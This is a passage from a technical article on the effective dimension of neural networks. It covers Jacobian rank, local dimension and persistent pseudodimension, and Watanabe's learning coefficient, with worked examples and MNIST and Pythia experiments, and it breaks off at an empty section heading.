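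The two curves differ in the value of $K$ in Zhang and Kileel's bound. The sine curve meets the plane on which the first output equals some number $c$ wherever $\sin(ax_1) = c$. This happens up to about $A/\pi$ times when $a$ is at most $A$, and infinitely often when $a$ has no limit. The dimension determines how fast the number of balls grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but getting a sample size from it also requires a limit on how large or how winding the function space is.

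## How the dimension varies from one solution to another

Covering numbers and the VC dimension describe a whole function space, so they give the same bound for a network in that space that predicts well and for another that fits the same data but predicts badly. The rank of the Jacobian can differ between the two because it depends on the parameter setting. Several mathematicians therefore study the rank at the setting where training ends, hoping that it will explain which solutions generalise.

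### Local and batch dimension

The batch dimension of a setting $w$ on a finite list of inputs $X$ is the rank of the Jacobian at that setting and on those inputs. The local dimension of $w$ is the largest batch dimension over all finite lists:

$$\dim_X(w) = \operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial f_w(X)}{\partial w}, \qquad \dim(w) = \max_X\, \dim_X(w).$$

The function-space dimension $m$ is the largest local dimension over all parameter settings. The batch dimension is at most the local dimension, which is at most $m$. For ReLU networks, the lists of inputs leave out any input at which some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, because the output may have no derivative there.

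A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output shows how the three numbers can differ. It computes

$$f(x) = e_1\max(0, a_1x + b_1) + e_2\max(0, a_2x + b_2) + g,$$

with seven parameters and $m = 5$. Let the first neuron compute $\max(0, x)$, with $a_1 = e_1 = 1$ and $b_1 = g = 0$. The inputs are $-1$, $0.4$, $0.8$, $1.5$ and $2$. Only the second neuron varies:

| Second neuron | $a_2$ | $b_2$ | $e_2$ | Batch dimension | Local dimension |
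|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for $x > 1$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| On for $x > 3$ | 1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Never on | 0 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| On for $x > 1$, outgoing weight zero | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first neuron and the constant $g$ always supply three directions, because the bend can move, the slope after it can change, and the whole graph can shift up or down. In the first row, the second neuron adds another bend and slope. In the second row, it is off on all five inputs, so small changes to its three parameters have no effect on the five outputs. Adding two larger inputs, such as 4 and 5, would recover the missing directions, so the local dimension is still 5. In the third row, the neuron is off on every input, not only these five, so its parameters don't add to the local dimension either. In the last row, the output multiplies the neuron by zero, so changing its incoming weight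 or bias has no effect, but changing $e_2$ does.

The last two settings compute the same function, $\max(0, x)$, but their local dimensions are 3 and 4. The local dimension therefore depends on the parameter setting, not just the function. Grigsby and colleagues showed this in 2022 with examples of fibres (sets of settings that compute the same function) in which the local dimension varies. The optimistic sample size from the section on exact examples uses the smallest local dimension in the fibre.

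For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, give an exact formula. With $N_0$ inputs, $N_1$ hidden neurons and $N_2$ outputs, the local dimension is

$$N_1(N_0 + N_2 - 1) - (N_0 - 1)\,z,$$

where $z$ is the number of neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. The formula requires that every neuron has some non-zero incoming weight and that no two neurons have proportional incoming weights. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, an ordinary neuron contributes 793 dimensions, and one with no outgoing weights contributes 10. Finkel and colleagues also prove that almost every setting of such a network has the largest possible local dimension. The third row of the table is similarly exceptional, since the slightest change to $a_2$ switches the neuron on for inputs far from zero.

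### Whole regions with a lower rank

In deeper networks, a low local dimension can persist under small changes to the parameters. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights. The neurons before it never output a negative number, so its weighted sum is negative on every input and stays negative if the weights change slightly. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, use this example to show that many values of the rank occur on regions of positive volume.

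In the MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, such a dead neuron in the second hidden layer has 30 incoming weights, a bias and 30 outgoing weights, none of which affects the output. The maximum dimension of 25,630 already excludes one of these 61 parameter directions because of the rescaling symmetry, so each such neuron lowers the local dimension by at least another 60.

The activation pattern on a list of inputs records which neurons are on for which inputs. While the pattern stays the same, each output (before any final softmax) is a polynomial in the parameters. A matrix of polynomials has its highest rank everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues conclude that the parameter space divides into finitely many regions, one for each pattern, and that the batch dimension is constant on each region except on a set of zero volume. They also prove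 that reordering or rescaling neurons leaves the rank unchanged. Common measures based on the size of the weights or the flatness of the training error lack this property.

Their smallest example is a single neuron, $e\max(0, ax + b) + g$, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It has four parameters and $m = 3$, and the batch dimension depends on where the neuron is on:

- If it is off on all three inputs, only $g$ matters, and the batch dimension is 1.
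- If it is on for just one of them, which must be 0 or 2, the batch dimension is 2.
- If it is on for two neighbouring inputs, the batch dimension is 3.
- If it is on for all three, the outputs lie on a straight line, and the batch dimension is 2.

A neuron that never switches thus lowers the rank whether it is always off or always on. In larger networks, neurons that switch together also lower it. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) calculates the redundancy for a network with one hidden layer and no biases when the inputs produce only two activation patterns. One group of neurons is on only for the first pattern, another only for the second, and a third for both. Each group acts as a linear network, so an invertible matrix can mix its neurons without changing the outputs. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 20 neurons in each group, the calculation gives at least $3 \times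 20^2 = 1{,}200$ redundant dimensions out of 12,000. The rescalings account for only 60 of them.

The single neuron also shows why training might favour regions of low rank. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, it can produce any three outputs that only rise or only fall. It fits the targets 0, 1, 3 exactly, with a batch dimension of 3. It cannot fit 0, 1, 0, and its closest outputs in squared error are 0, ½, ½ and ½, ½, 0. In both cases the neuron is on for only one input, so the batch dimension is 2. These nearest points lie on the edge of the set of possible outputs, where the dimension is lower. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues propose that something similar happens in large networks and call it geometry-induced implicit regularisation. They illustrate the idea with a schematic picture and support it with experiments, but do not prove it.

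At random settings, the rank can reach its maximum if the inputs are varied enough. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reports the numerical rank for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks at five calibrated random settings each. The rank was always the parameter count minus the number of hidden units, the value expected from rescaling alone. Other networks can have a lower rank even at random settings, because the regions of parameter space with dead neurons have positive volume. According to *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, earlier experiments also found that the estimated local dimension varies across parameter space.

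### A local version of the VC dimension

A low rank would matter for sample complexity if it limited how many ways the network can label points. Elisenda Grigsby and Kathryn Lindsey look for such a link in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*. They fix a parameter setting $w_0$ and use the network's outputs there as thresholds. A list of inputs is persistently pseudo-shattered at $w_0$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, settings within $\varepsilon$ of $w_0$ produce every combination of outputs above and below the thresholds. The persistent pseudodimension at $w_0$ is the length of the longest such list.

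For the class $\sin(ax)$, the persistent pseudodimension is 1 at almost every $a$, although the VC dimension is infinite. On a fixed list of inputs, a small enough increase in $a$ moves each output in one direction, and a small decrease moves it in the opposite direction. Only two combinations of directions are possible, so the dimension can't be 2, which would require four combinations on two inputs.

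The definition fixes the list of inputs first and then shrinks the neighbourhood, and this order matters. If the neighbourhood has a fixed size instead, some inputs are so large that $\sin(ax)$ passes through many cycles as $a$ varies within it, so the nearby functions pseudo-shatter lists of any length. Grigsby and Lindsey point out that the two orders can give different answers in general.

Their main theorem covers ReLU networks with one output. For almost every setting,

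$$\text{local dimension} \;\le\; \text{persistent pseudodimension} \;\le\; R,$$

where $R$ is a second kind of rank, maximised over lists of inputs. The lower bound follows from the inverse function theorem, as for the ordinary pseudo-dimension.

The upper bound is the number of linearly independent rows of the Jacobian when each entry is treated as a polynomial in the parameters. The coefficients relating the rows must be the same at every nearby parameter setting. If one row is a weighted sum of the others with such coefficients, the change in that output is always the same weighted sum of the changes in the others. The changes then cannot have one combination of signs, as in the proof of Dudley's theorem.

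Grigsby and Lindsey give an example in which the two ranks differ. A model with three parameters has the outputs

$$w_1,\quad w_2,\quad w_3,\quad w_3 - w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

on four inputs. The ordinary rank is 3 everywhere, but the rank with fixed weights is 4, because the weights that express the fourth row through the others change with $w_1$ and $w_2$. At the setting where all three parameters are zero, arbitrarily small changes produce all 16 combinations of signs, so the persistent pseudodimension is larger than the batch dimension. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both non-zero, however, the squares are negligible next to the first-order changes, and two of the 16 combinations never occur nearby. On this list the two dimensions then agree at 3, although the upper bound is still 4.

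### The conjecture that the two dimensions are equal

Grigsby and Lindsey conjecture that the local dimension and the persistent pseudodimension are equal at almost every parameter setting of a ReLU network with one output. Their theorem implies this for networks with one hidden layer. While the activation pattern stays the same, each neuron adds a linear function plus a constant on the part of the input space where it is on. If the neuron's outgoing weight is not zero, small parameter changes can alter that function in any way. The function space is therefore flat near the setting, and the two ranks are equal.

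In deeper networks the weights of successive layers multiply, so the function space is curved and $R$ can be much larger than the local dimension. Grigsby and Lindsey bound $R$ using a matrix with one column for each path from an input or a bias to the output. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output has 151 parameters and $m = 131$, but 311 paths. If the boundary of every first-layer neuron visibly crosses the boundary of every second-layer neuron, the paths are independent and $R$ is 311. The upper bound is then too loose to prove the conjecture for deep networks, and a proof needs a different argument.

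For a list of inputs chosen in advance, the two quantities agree at almost every setting. Suppose the list has three inputs and a batch dimension of 2. Near a typical setting, the possible outputs form a smooth surface in three-dimensional space. If the surface is tilted relative to all three axes, it misses two of the eight sign combinations, just as the plane $y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = 0$ contains no point with three positive coordinates. If one output varies independently of the others, the same reasoning applies to the remaining two. The argument is the same for longer lists. For each list the exceptional settings have zero volume, but there are infinitely many lists, and the definition lets the list depend on the setting. The open part of the conjecture is whether a list chosen to suit the setting can do better than one chosen in advance.

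If the persistent pseudodimension equals the local dimension, as conjectured, it would be easy to calculate, since finding a matrix rank is much simpler than checking combinations of signs. Grigsby and Lindsey also prove a local form of the Sauer–Shelah lemma, with the persistent pseudodimension in place of the VC dimension. Under the conjecture, the number of sign combinations that persist on $n$ inputs would therefore grow no faster than $n$ to the power of the local dimension.

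That would still not bound the error of a trained network, because uniform convergence needs a bound for every function that training could return. Training moves the parameters a finite distance, usually through many regions, whereas the persistent pseudodimension describes only an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of one parameter setting. Grigsby and Lindsey name error bounds that depend on the parameter setting as the goal of later work.

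Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for the fat-shattering dimension, which adds a margin $\gamma$ to the pseudo-dimension. A set of functions fat-shatters a list of inputs if there are thresholds such that, for every way of dividing the list in two, some function is at least $\gamma$ above the thresholds on one part and at least $\gamma$ below them on the other. The fat-shattering dimension is the length of the longest such list. Its local version allows only settings within $\varepsilon$ of $w$. For almost every $w$ and every $\varepsilon$, there is a margin $\gamma > 0$ at which the local fat-shattering dimension is at least the local dimension.

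The margin $\gamma$ can be very small. If the slope and intercept of a line can each change by at most 0.01, its outputs on inputs between 0 and 1 change by at most 0.02, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.02. Differences this small have little effect on the error. The inequality also cannot provide a guarantee, because it implies that a neighbourhood with a high local dimension is complex, but not that one with a low local dimension is simple.

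### The rank of networks trained on MNIST

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured the batch dimension of networks with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of equal width and ten outputs. They trained the networks on 6,000 MNIST images by stochastic gradient descent and tested them on 20,000 others. For each trained network, they calculated the rank on the training images, on the test images and, to estimate the local dimension, on up to 40,000 images of random Gaussian pixels. A network of width $k$ has $2k^2 + 797k + 10$ parameters, and its largest possible rank is $3k$ lower.

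A large enough random sample reaches the local dimension with high probability, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a bound on the size required. If the rarest activation pattern has probability $q$ and the smallest set of inputs that reaches the local dimension has $n^*$ elements, then $n \ge 2n^*/q$ random inputs fail to reach it with probability at most $4/(nq)$. This bound is far too pessimistic for a network of width 30. The first layer alone typically has $2^{30}$ patterns, and a local dimension of 25,630 needs at least 2,563 inputs, so the theorem requires more than five trillion images. In the experiment, 20,000 were enough to reach the maximum rank before training.

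The first experiment varied the width from 1 to 85. Networks of width 12 (9,862 parameters) or more classified every training image correctly. The test error kept falling, from 10.1% at width 12 to 5.8% at width 85 (82,205 parameters). On random images, the rank was almost always at or near its maximum. The ranks on the training and test images were close to each other up to width 25 (21,185 parameters), and beyond that the rank on the training images was lower. Both ranks grew more and more slowly as the network widened, while the maximum rank grew almost in proportion to the parameter count.

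The second experiment followed a network of width 30 for 3,000 passes through the training data. The network classified all the training images correctly by pass 120. Its rank on the training images fell consistently during training, and its rank on the test images fell more gently. On random images, the rank fell by 861, from the maximum of 25,630 to 24,769. This is only slightly more than the 814 dimensions that would be lost if a single first-layer neuron were off on every random image.

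The other experiments made the task harder by adding noise to the images or by replacing up to 4,500 of the 6,000 training labels with random ones. The networks still fitted all the training labels. The results were:

| Change | Batch dimension on training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 12 to 85 | Rises, but more and more slowly | Falls from 10.1% to 5.8% |
| Longer training, width 30 | Falls | Falls |
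| Noisier images, width 30 | Rises almost to the maximum | Rises |
| More random labels, width 30 | Rises up to 500 random labels, then roughly steady | Rises from 8% to 73% |
| More random labels, widths 50 and 60 | Rises more clearly | Rises similarly |

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues conclude that the rank increases with the complexity of the function that the network learns. The best evidence is training on random labels, which changes only the labels and not the images or the architecture. But the rank does not predict the test error. Across widths, the error falls as the rank rises, while for noisy images and random labels the error rises with the rank. At width 30, the error rises far above 8% while the rank barely changes. Lok explains that the rank can fail to track the error because, in a linear model, the Jacobian is the same at every parameter setting, so the best and worst fits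 have the same rank.

### What the measured rank depends on

Some of the difference in batch dimension between digits and random images comes from blank pixels rather than learning. If a pixel is blank in every image, the weights that connect it to the first hidden layer never affect an output, so each blank pixel lowers the batch dimension by up to the width of that layer. With 100 such pixels and a width of 30, the reduction would be up to 3,000 dimensions out of 25,630, before any training. Random images have no blank pixels, so their batch dimension can reach the maximum. Adding noise to the digits fills in the blank pixels, which raises the batch dimension even if the network learns nothing more complicated. However, blank pixels cannot explain why the dimension falls during training or rises with random labels, because neither training nor changing the labels alters the images.

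The number of images also limits the rank. The Jacobian has one row for each output on each image, so 6,000 training images with ten outputs give 60,000 rows, and the rank cannot exceed that. The largest possible rank over all inputs is more than 60,000 from width 65 upwards and reaches 81,950 at width 85, so the curve for the training images must fall below the maximum at those widths, whatever the network learns. This limit does not explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears at smaller widths and on the 20,000 test images, which give 200,000 rows.

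The calculated rank also depends on a numerical cut-off. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use the standard routines of NumPy and PyTorch, which by default count a singular value as zero if it is below a threshold proportional to the largest singular value, the longer side of the matrix and the precision of the arithmetic. For a matrix with 60,000 rows and fewer columns, the threshold is about 0.7% of the largest singular value in single precision and about $10^{-11}$ of it in double precision. A direction with a weak but real effect on the outputs can therefore count towards the rank in double precision but not in single precision.

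The noise experiment suggests that such weak directions matter. In exact arithmetic, even very faint noise should restore most of the directions that blank pixels removed, because the rank does not depend on how small a non-zero pixel value is. But the measured rank approaches the maximum only as the noise amplitude nears 1.

The cut-off could also contribute to the fall during training. If the Jacobian includes the final softmax, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities, its entries shrink as the network's predictions become more confident. When the network gives one class a probability of 0.9999 for an image, the derivatives of the probabilities are about 10,000 times smaller than those of the softmax inputs. More singular values can then drop below the cut-off as training continues, even if the activation pattern stays the same.

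*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) connects the rank to the shape of a loss function, the squared distance between a network's outputs on a list of inputs and those of the trained network. The trained network fits this target perfectly, so the Hessian there has the same rank as the Jacobian, as in the calculations of Couto and colleagues. This rank, the batch dimension, counts a small eigenvalue of the Hessian the same as a large one, although the network's predictions hardly depend on the small eigenvalue's direction.

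Bona-Pellissier and colleagues write that the formal connection between local complexity and the gap between training and true error "is still missing". To supply it, a theorem would have to bound that gap from above when the rank is low and allow for directions that are weak but not exactly redundant.

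## The learning coefficient: counting dimensions by volume

The rank of the Jacobian counts a parameter direction only if it changes the outputs to first order. It therefore misses the many directions that change the function only to second order, or only when another parameter also changes. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined a finer count, based on the volume of parameter space that comes within a small error of the truth and how fast that volume shrinks as the allowed error decreases.

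### Volume and its exponent

The excess error of a setting is its true error minus the lowest true error the model can reach. Let $\operatorname{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the settings with excess error at most $\varepsilon$.

For the line $ax + b$, with inputs uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and a true function that is zero everywhere, the average squared error is $a^2/3 + b^2$, so the parameter settings with error at most $\varepsilon$ fill an ellipse of area $\sqrt3\,\pi\varepsilon$. This model is regular, meaning each function has only one setting and moving away from the best setting in any direction raises the error quadratically. In a regular model with $p$ parameters, the low-error settings form an ellipsoid whose $p$ axes are all proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{p/2}$.

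For $(a + b)x$ the error is $(a+b)^2/3$. The parameter settings with error below $\varepsilon$ form a strip along the line $a + b = 0$. Its width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and its length is fixed, so its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The exponent is $m/2 = 1/2$ rather than $p/2 = 1$.

Watanabe proved that for a very wide range of models the volume behaves, for small $\varepsilon$, like

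$$\operatorname{Vol}(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\mu - 1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $\mu \ge 1$ is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the allowed error is halved. Since $\lambda = p/2$ in a regular model, $2\lambda$ acts as a dimension. It is 2 for the line and 1 for $(a+b)x$, but it need not be a whole number. If the error is $a^2 + b^4$, then $a$ can range up to about $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $b$ up to about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, so $2\lambda = 3/2$, and $b$ counts as half a dimension.

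### Two parameters for the price of one

The model $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$ has two parameters. Its derivatives with respect to them are $\tanh(bx)$ and $ax/\cosh^2(bx)$, which are linearly independent unless $a$ or $b$ is zero, so $m = 2$. Suppose the true function is zero and $a$, $b$ and the inputs all lie between $-1$ and $1$. Then $|\tanh(bx)|$ is between $0.76|bx|$ and $|bx|$, so the average squared error lies between two constant multiples of $a^2b^2$. Constant factors do not affect the exponent, so $a^2b^2$ can replace the error.

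The low-error settings are those with $|ab| \le r$, where $r = \sqrt\varepsilon$. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, every $b$ qualifies if $a$ is below $r$, and for larger $a$ the limit on $b$ is $r/a$. The four quarters together have area

$$4\left(r + \int_r^1 \frac{r}{a}\,da\right) = 4r\left(1 + \log\frac1r\right) = 4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac12\log\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

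So $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 2$, whereas a regular model with two parameters has $\lambda = 1$. The low-error region is a cross with arms along both axes, because the function is zero whenever either parameter is zero. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ its area is 0.032. For a regular model with error $a^2 + b^2$, the region is a disc with about one ten-thousandth of that area.

If the true function is $0.5\tanh(0.8x)$ instead, the error is quadratic near both $(0.5, 0.8)$ and $(-0.5, -0.8)$, and $\lambda = 1$. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the true function, unlike $m$ and the VC dimension. For the zero function, the Jacobian at $a = b = 0$ has rank 0, the volume count $2\lambda$ is 1, and $m$ is 2. Here $m$ overstates how much data learning requires, because the true function is simpler than those the model typically computes.

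For two-parameter models, $\lambda$ can also be found graphically. Each term $a^ib^j$ of the error is plotted as the point $(i, j)$, and the region above and to the right of any of these points is extended to its convex hull. If the diagonal enters the hull at $(\delta, \delta)$, then $\lambda = 1/\delta$. For $a^2b^2$ it enters at $(2, 2)$, which gives $1/2$ again, and for $a^2 + b^2$ it enters at $(1, 1)$, which gives 1. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) turns this method into an algorithm that always finishes.

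The method needs suitable coordinates. Expanding $(a+b)^2$ gives the same region as $a^2 + b^2$, so the method wrongly gives $\lambda = 1$. With $c = a + b$ as a coordinate, the error is $c^2$, the diagonal enters at $(2, 2)$, and $\lambda$ is $1/2$, the value found earlier from the strip. The algorithm finds such coordinates automatically. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied it to polynomial networks that use the same weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower $\lambda$.

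### Free energy and the BIC

The learning coefficient determines how a Bayesian learner behaves on large samples. The learner starts from a prior, a distribution over parameter settings, and reweights each setting by the probability it assigns to the data. The average of that probability over the prior is the marginal likelihood, and the free energy is its negative logarithm. A low free energy means the model as a whole fits the data well.

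Measure the error of a setting by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an example. A setting with excess error $K$ then gives $n$ examples a probability lower by a factor of about $e^{-nK}$. Only settings with $K$ up to about $1/n$ contribute much to the average, and their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The free energy is therefore

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n,$$

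where $L_n(w^*)$ is the average training loss at the best setting $w^*$. The next term is $-(\mu - 1)\log\log n$.

In the regular case, the second term is $(p/2)\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians use to choose between models. When the true function is zero and $n$ is a million, the BIC gives $a\tanh(bx)$ a penalty of 13.8. The correct leading term is 6.9, and the multiplicity lowers the penalty by a further 2.6. The BIC can therefore reject a model whose extra parameters warrant only a small penalty.

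The second consequence is that the expected excess error of a Bayesian prediction is about $\lambda/n$. A Bayesian learner predicts the next example by averaging over all the reweighted settings, and its loss on that example equals the increase in free energy from $n$ to $n + 1$ examples. The penalty grows by $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n \approx \lambda/n$, which gives the excess error. For regression with noise of variance 1, this error is half the mean squared difference from the truth, so the regular case gives a mean squared difference of $p/n$, the standard result for linear regression. Reaching an excess error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\lambda/\varepsilon$ examples.

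Both formulas assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the loss is an analytic function of the parameters, the parameters lie in a bounded region, and the prior is positive at the best settings. They also assume that all the best settings describe the same distribution, and that the random fluctuations of the loss are small where the excess error is small. These last two conditions hold automatically if the model contains the true distribution. ReLU networks violate the analyticity condition. Both formulas are limits for large $n$, so they are not guaranteed to be accurate at any particular sample size.

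### Phase-space dimension

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby arrived at the same count by asking how much past data reveal about future data. *Information Theory and Learning* (Nemenman, 2000) gives a longer account and calls this quantity the predictive information. If an unknown setting of a finite-dimensional model generates the data, the predictive information grows like a constant times $\log n$. Nemenman describes the constant as counting the parameters or, more precisely, the effective dimension of the model class.

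That effective dimension is the phase-space dimension, which Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define by how the volume of models close to the truth grows with distance. If the volume within error $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, the phase-space dimension is $d$, so it equals $2\lambda$. They distinguish it from the parameter count and the VC dimension. The phase-space dimension sets the coefficient of $\log n$, while the VC dimension affects how large $n$ must be before the $\log n$ term describes the learner.

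The volume argument uses true errors, but the learner can measure only training errors. Without uniform convergence, a parameter setting far from the optimum could fit the sample by chance and dominate the average. A finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence only once the sample size $n$ is far larger than the VC dimension.

In the class $\sin(ax)$, let $a$ lie between 0 and some limit $A$, and let its true value be positive. Only values of $a$ within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true one have low error, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for every $A$, but the VC dimension grows without bound as $A$ increases. A larger $A$ also spreads the prior more thinly, so raising $A$ from 100 to a million adds $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ to the free energy. This term does not grow with $n$, and $\lambda$ does not include it.

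### True functions simpler than the model

When the true function uses the model's full capacity, $\lambda$ is usually $m/2$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for typical functions of networks with one hidden layer and squared activations. For the earlier network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and two outputs, $m = 1{,}010$, so $\lambda = 505$.

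Linear networks show what happens between this case and the zero function. Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated the learning coefficient of two-layer linear networks in 2005, and Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give a formula for it at particular settings. With 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, $p$ is 10,000 and $m$ is 7,500, and the formula gives:

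| Rank of the true matrix | Smallest Jacobian rank | $2\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,375 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 5,100 | 7,500 |
| 25 | 4,375 | 6,094 | 7,500 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

The second column is the optimistic sample size, which assumes that training starts close to the right setting. The Bayesian learner doesn't have this advantage, so it must also rule out small deviations in the unused neurons, which affect the output only through products of two weights. Those products add a term that the Jacobian doesn't capture, but the total stays below $m$ until the truth has full rank.

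The gap is much larger for a wide tanh network. Take 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons, one output and no biases, which gives $p = m = 101{,}000$. Suppose three neurons are enough to compute the truth. The 303 weights of these active neurons must be accurate to about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For each of the other 997 neurons, an outgoing weight of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or less is enough, and its 100 incoming weights can take any value. The volume of low-error settings is then at least of order $\varepsilon^{(303 + 997)/2}$, so $2\lambda$ is at most 1,300. Each additional neuron adds 101 to $m$ but at most 1 to this bound. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a general upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations.

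A simple true function does not always lower the learning coefficient. The model $(a^2 + b^2 + c^2)x$ has $m = 1$, because the function depends only on the sum of squares. When the true function is zero, the error is proportional to $(a^2 + b^2 + c^2)^2$, so the low-error settings form a ball of radius about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, so $2\lambda = 3/2$, which is more than $m$. This happens because the zero function lies on the edge of the function space, and only a small share of the parameter volume lies near it. The dimension $m$ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on $2\lambda$, which depends on how the parameter map spreads volume over the functions.

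### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to a small ball around one setting $w^*$, usually the end point of training. No one can measure volumes directly in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent from a random walk. The walk starts at $w^*$ and takes noisy gradient steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards $w^*$. If it visits each setting with a probability proportional to $e^{-tK}$, where $K$ is the excess error, and the volume grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, then the average of $K$ along the walk is $\lambda/t$. Multiplying the average rise in loss by $t$ gives an estimate of $\lambda$. The theoretically recommended value of $t$ is $n/\log n$.

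Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients Aoyagi had derived, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower estimate and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. The exact coefficient of such a network is unknown, so only comparisons between similar runs are informative.

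Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the estimates on transformers with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the Pythia family of language models. They used compression as an independent check. Storing each weight to a limited precision moves the parameters to a nearby grid point, and the loss stays low if the grid cell fits inside the low-loss region. For a loss tolerance $\varepsilon$, this suggests that a network needs about

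$$\frac{\lambda}{p}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits per weight, so a network with a higher $\lambda$ needs a finer grid. For each of a series of checkpoints saved during training, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line related the required fineness to the estimated coefficient, with $R^2 = 0.98$.

The fit is less conclusive than it looks in the figure. The estimated coefficient and the fineness the models need both rise with training time in nearly all of these models, so any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with both. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The estimates are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic for models of this size. Taken literally, a coefficient of 500 for 6.9 billion parameters would mean less than a millionth of a bit per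 weight.

The settings of the random walk may explain part of this. The recommended temperature made the estimates unstable, so Urdshals and colleagues used $t = 30$. At that value, an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by about 3.3 on average during the walk, far more than the tolerance of 0.5 in the compression test. The walk therefore explored a wide region around the trained network rather than the small neighbourhood that defines $\lambda$.

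### From the coefficient to an error bound

The two Bayesian formulas do not cover a network trained to a single parameter setting. Muta and Imaizumi proved two results that need no Bayesian learner. The first is that the rank of the Hessian is at most $2\lambda$ at any local minimum of the true error, provided that the loss is analytic. The proof changes coordinates so that the error splits into a sum of squares, one for each unit of rank, plus a nonnegative remainder. Each square contributes $1/2$ to $\lambda$, and the remainder can only add to it.

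For $a\tanh(bx)$ at $a = b = 0$, the Hessian has rank 0 and $2\lambda = 1$, so the rank can be strictly less than $2\lambda$. Muta and Imaizumi illustrate this with a linear network that has three inputs, two hidden neurons and ten outputs, and a true matrix of rank 1. They compare three parameter settings that all compute the true matrix exactly. The values of $2\lambda$ at these settings are 14, 21 and 14, while $m$ is 22 and $p$ is 26. The Hessian's rank equals $2\lambda$ at the first two settings but is 12 at the third, where the unused neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

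The second result bounds the covering number of the losses near a setting $w_0$ with the lowest possible true error, for balls above a certain radius. The exponent is $2\lambda(w_0)$ instead of $p$. It follows that, with high probability, the gap between training and true error for every setting within a distance $\delta$ of $w_0$ is at most

$$96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(w_0)\,LB}{n}} + C\delta^2 + \eta,$$

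where $L$, $B$ and $C$ are constants of the loss near $w_0$ and $\eta$ is a small allowance that sets the probability. This is close to the missing theorem that Bona-Pellissier and colleagues asked for, an upper bound on the gap that improves when the local dimension is low.

The bound applies only if training ends within $\delta$ of a perfect setting, and the term $C\delta^2$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. The proof derives the exponent from the Hessian's rank and then replaces the rank with the larger number $2\lambda$, so keeping the rank would give a tighter bound. The effect of directions that matter only beyond second order is included in $C\delta^2$. In numerical tests on networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, $2\lambda$ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. Tests on ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover, did not clearly support this.

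### Objections and replies

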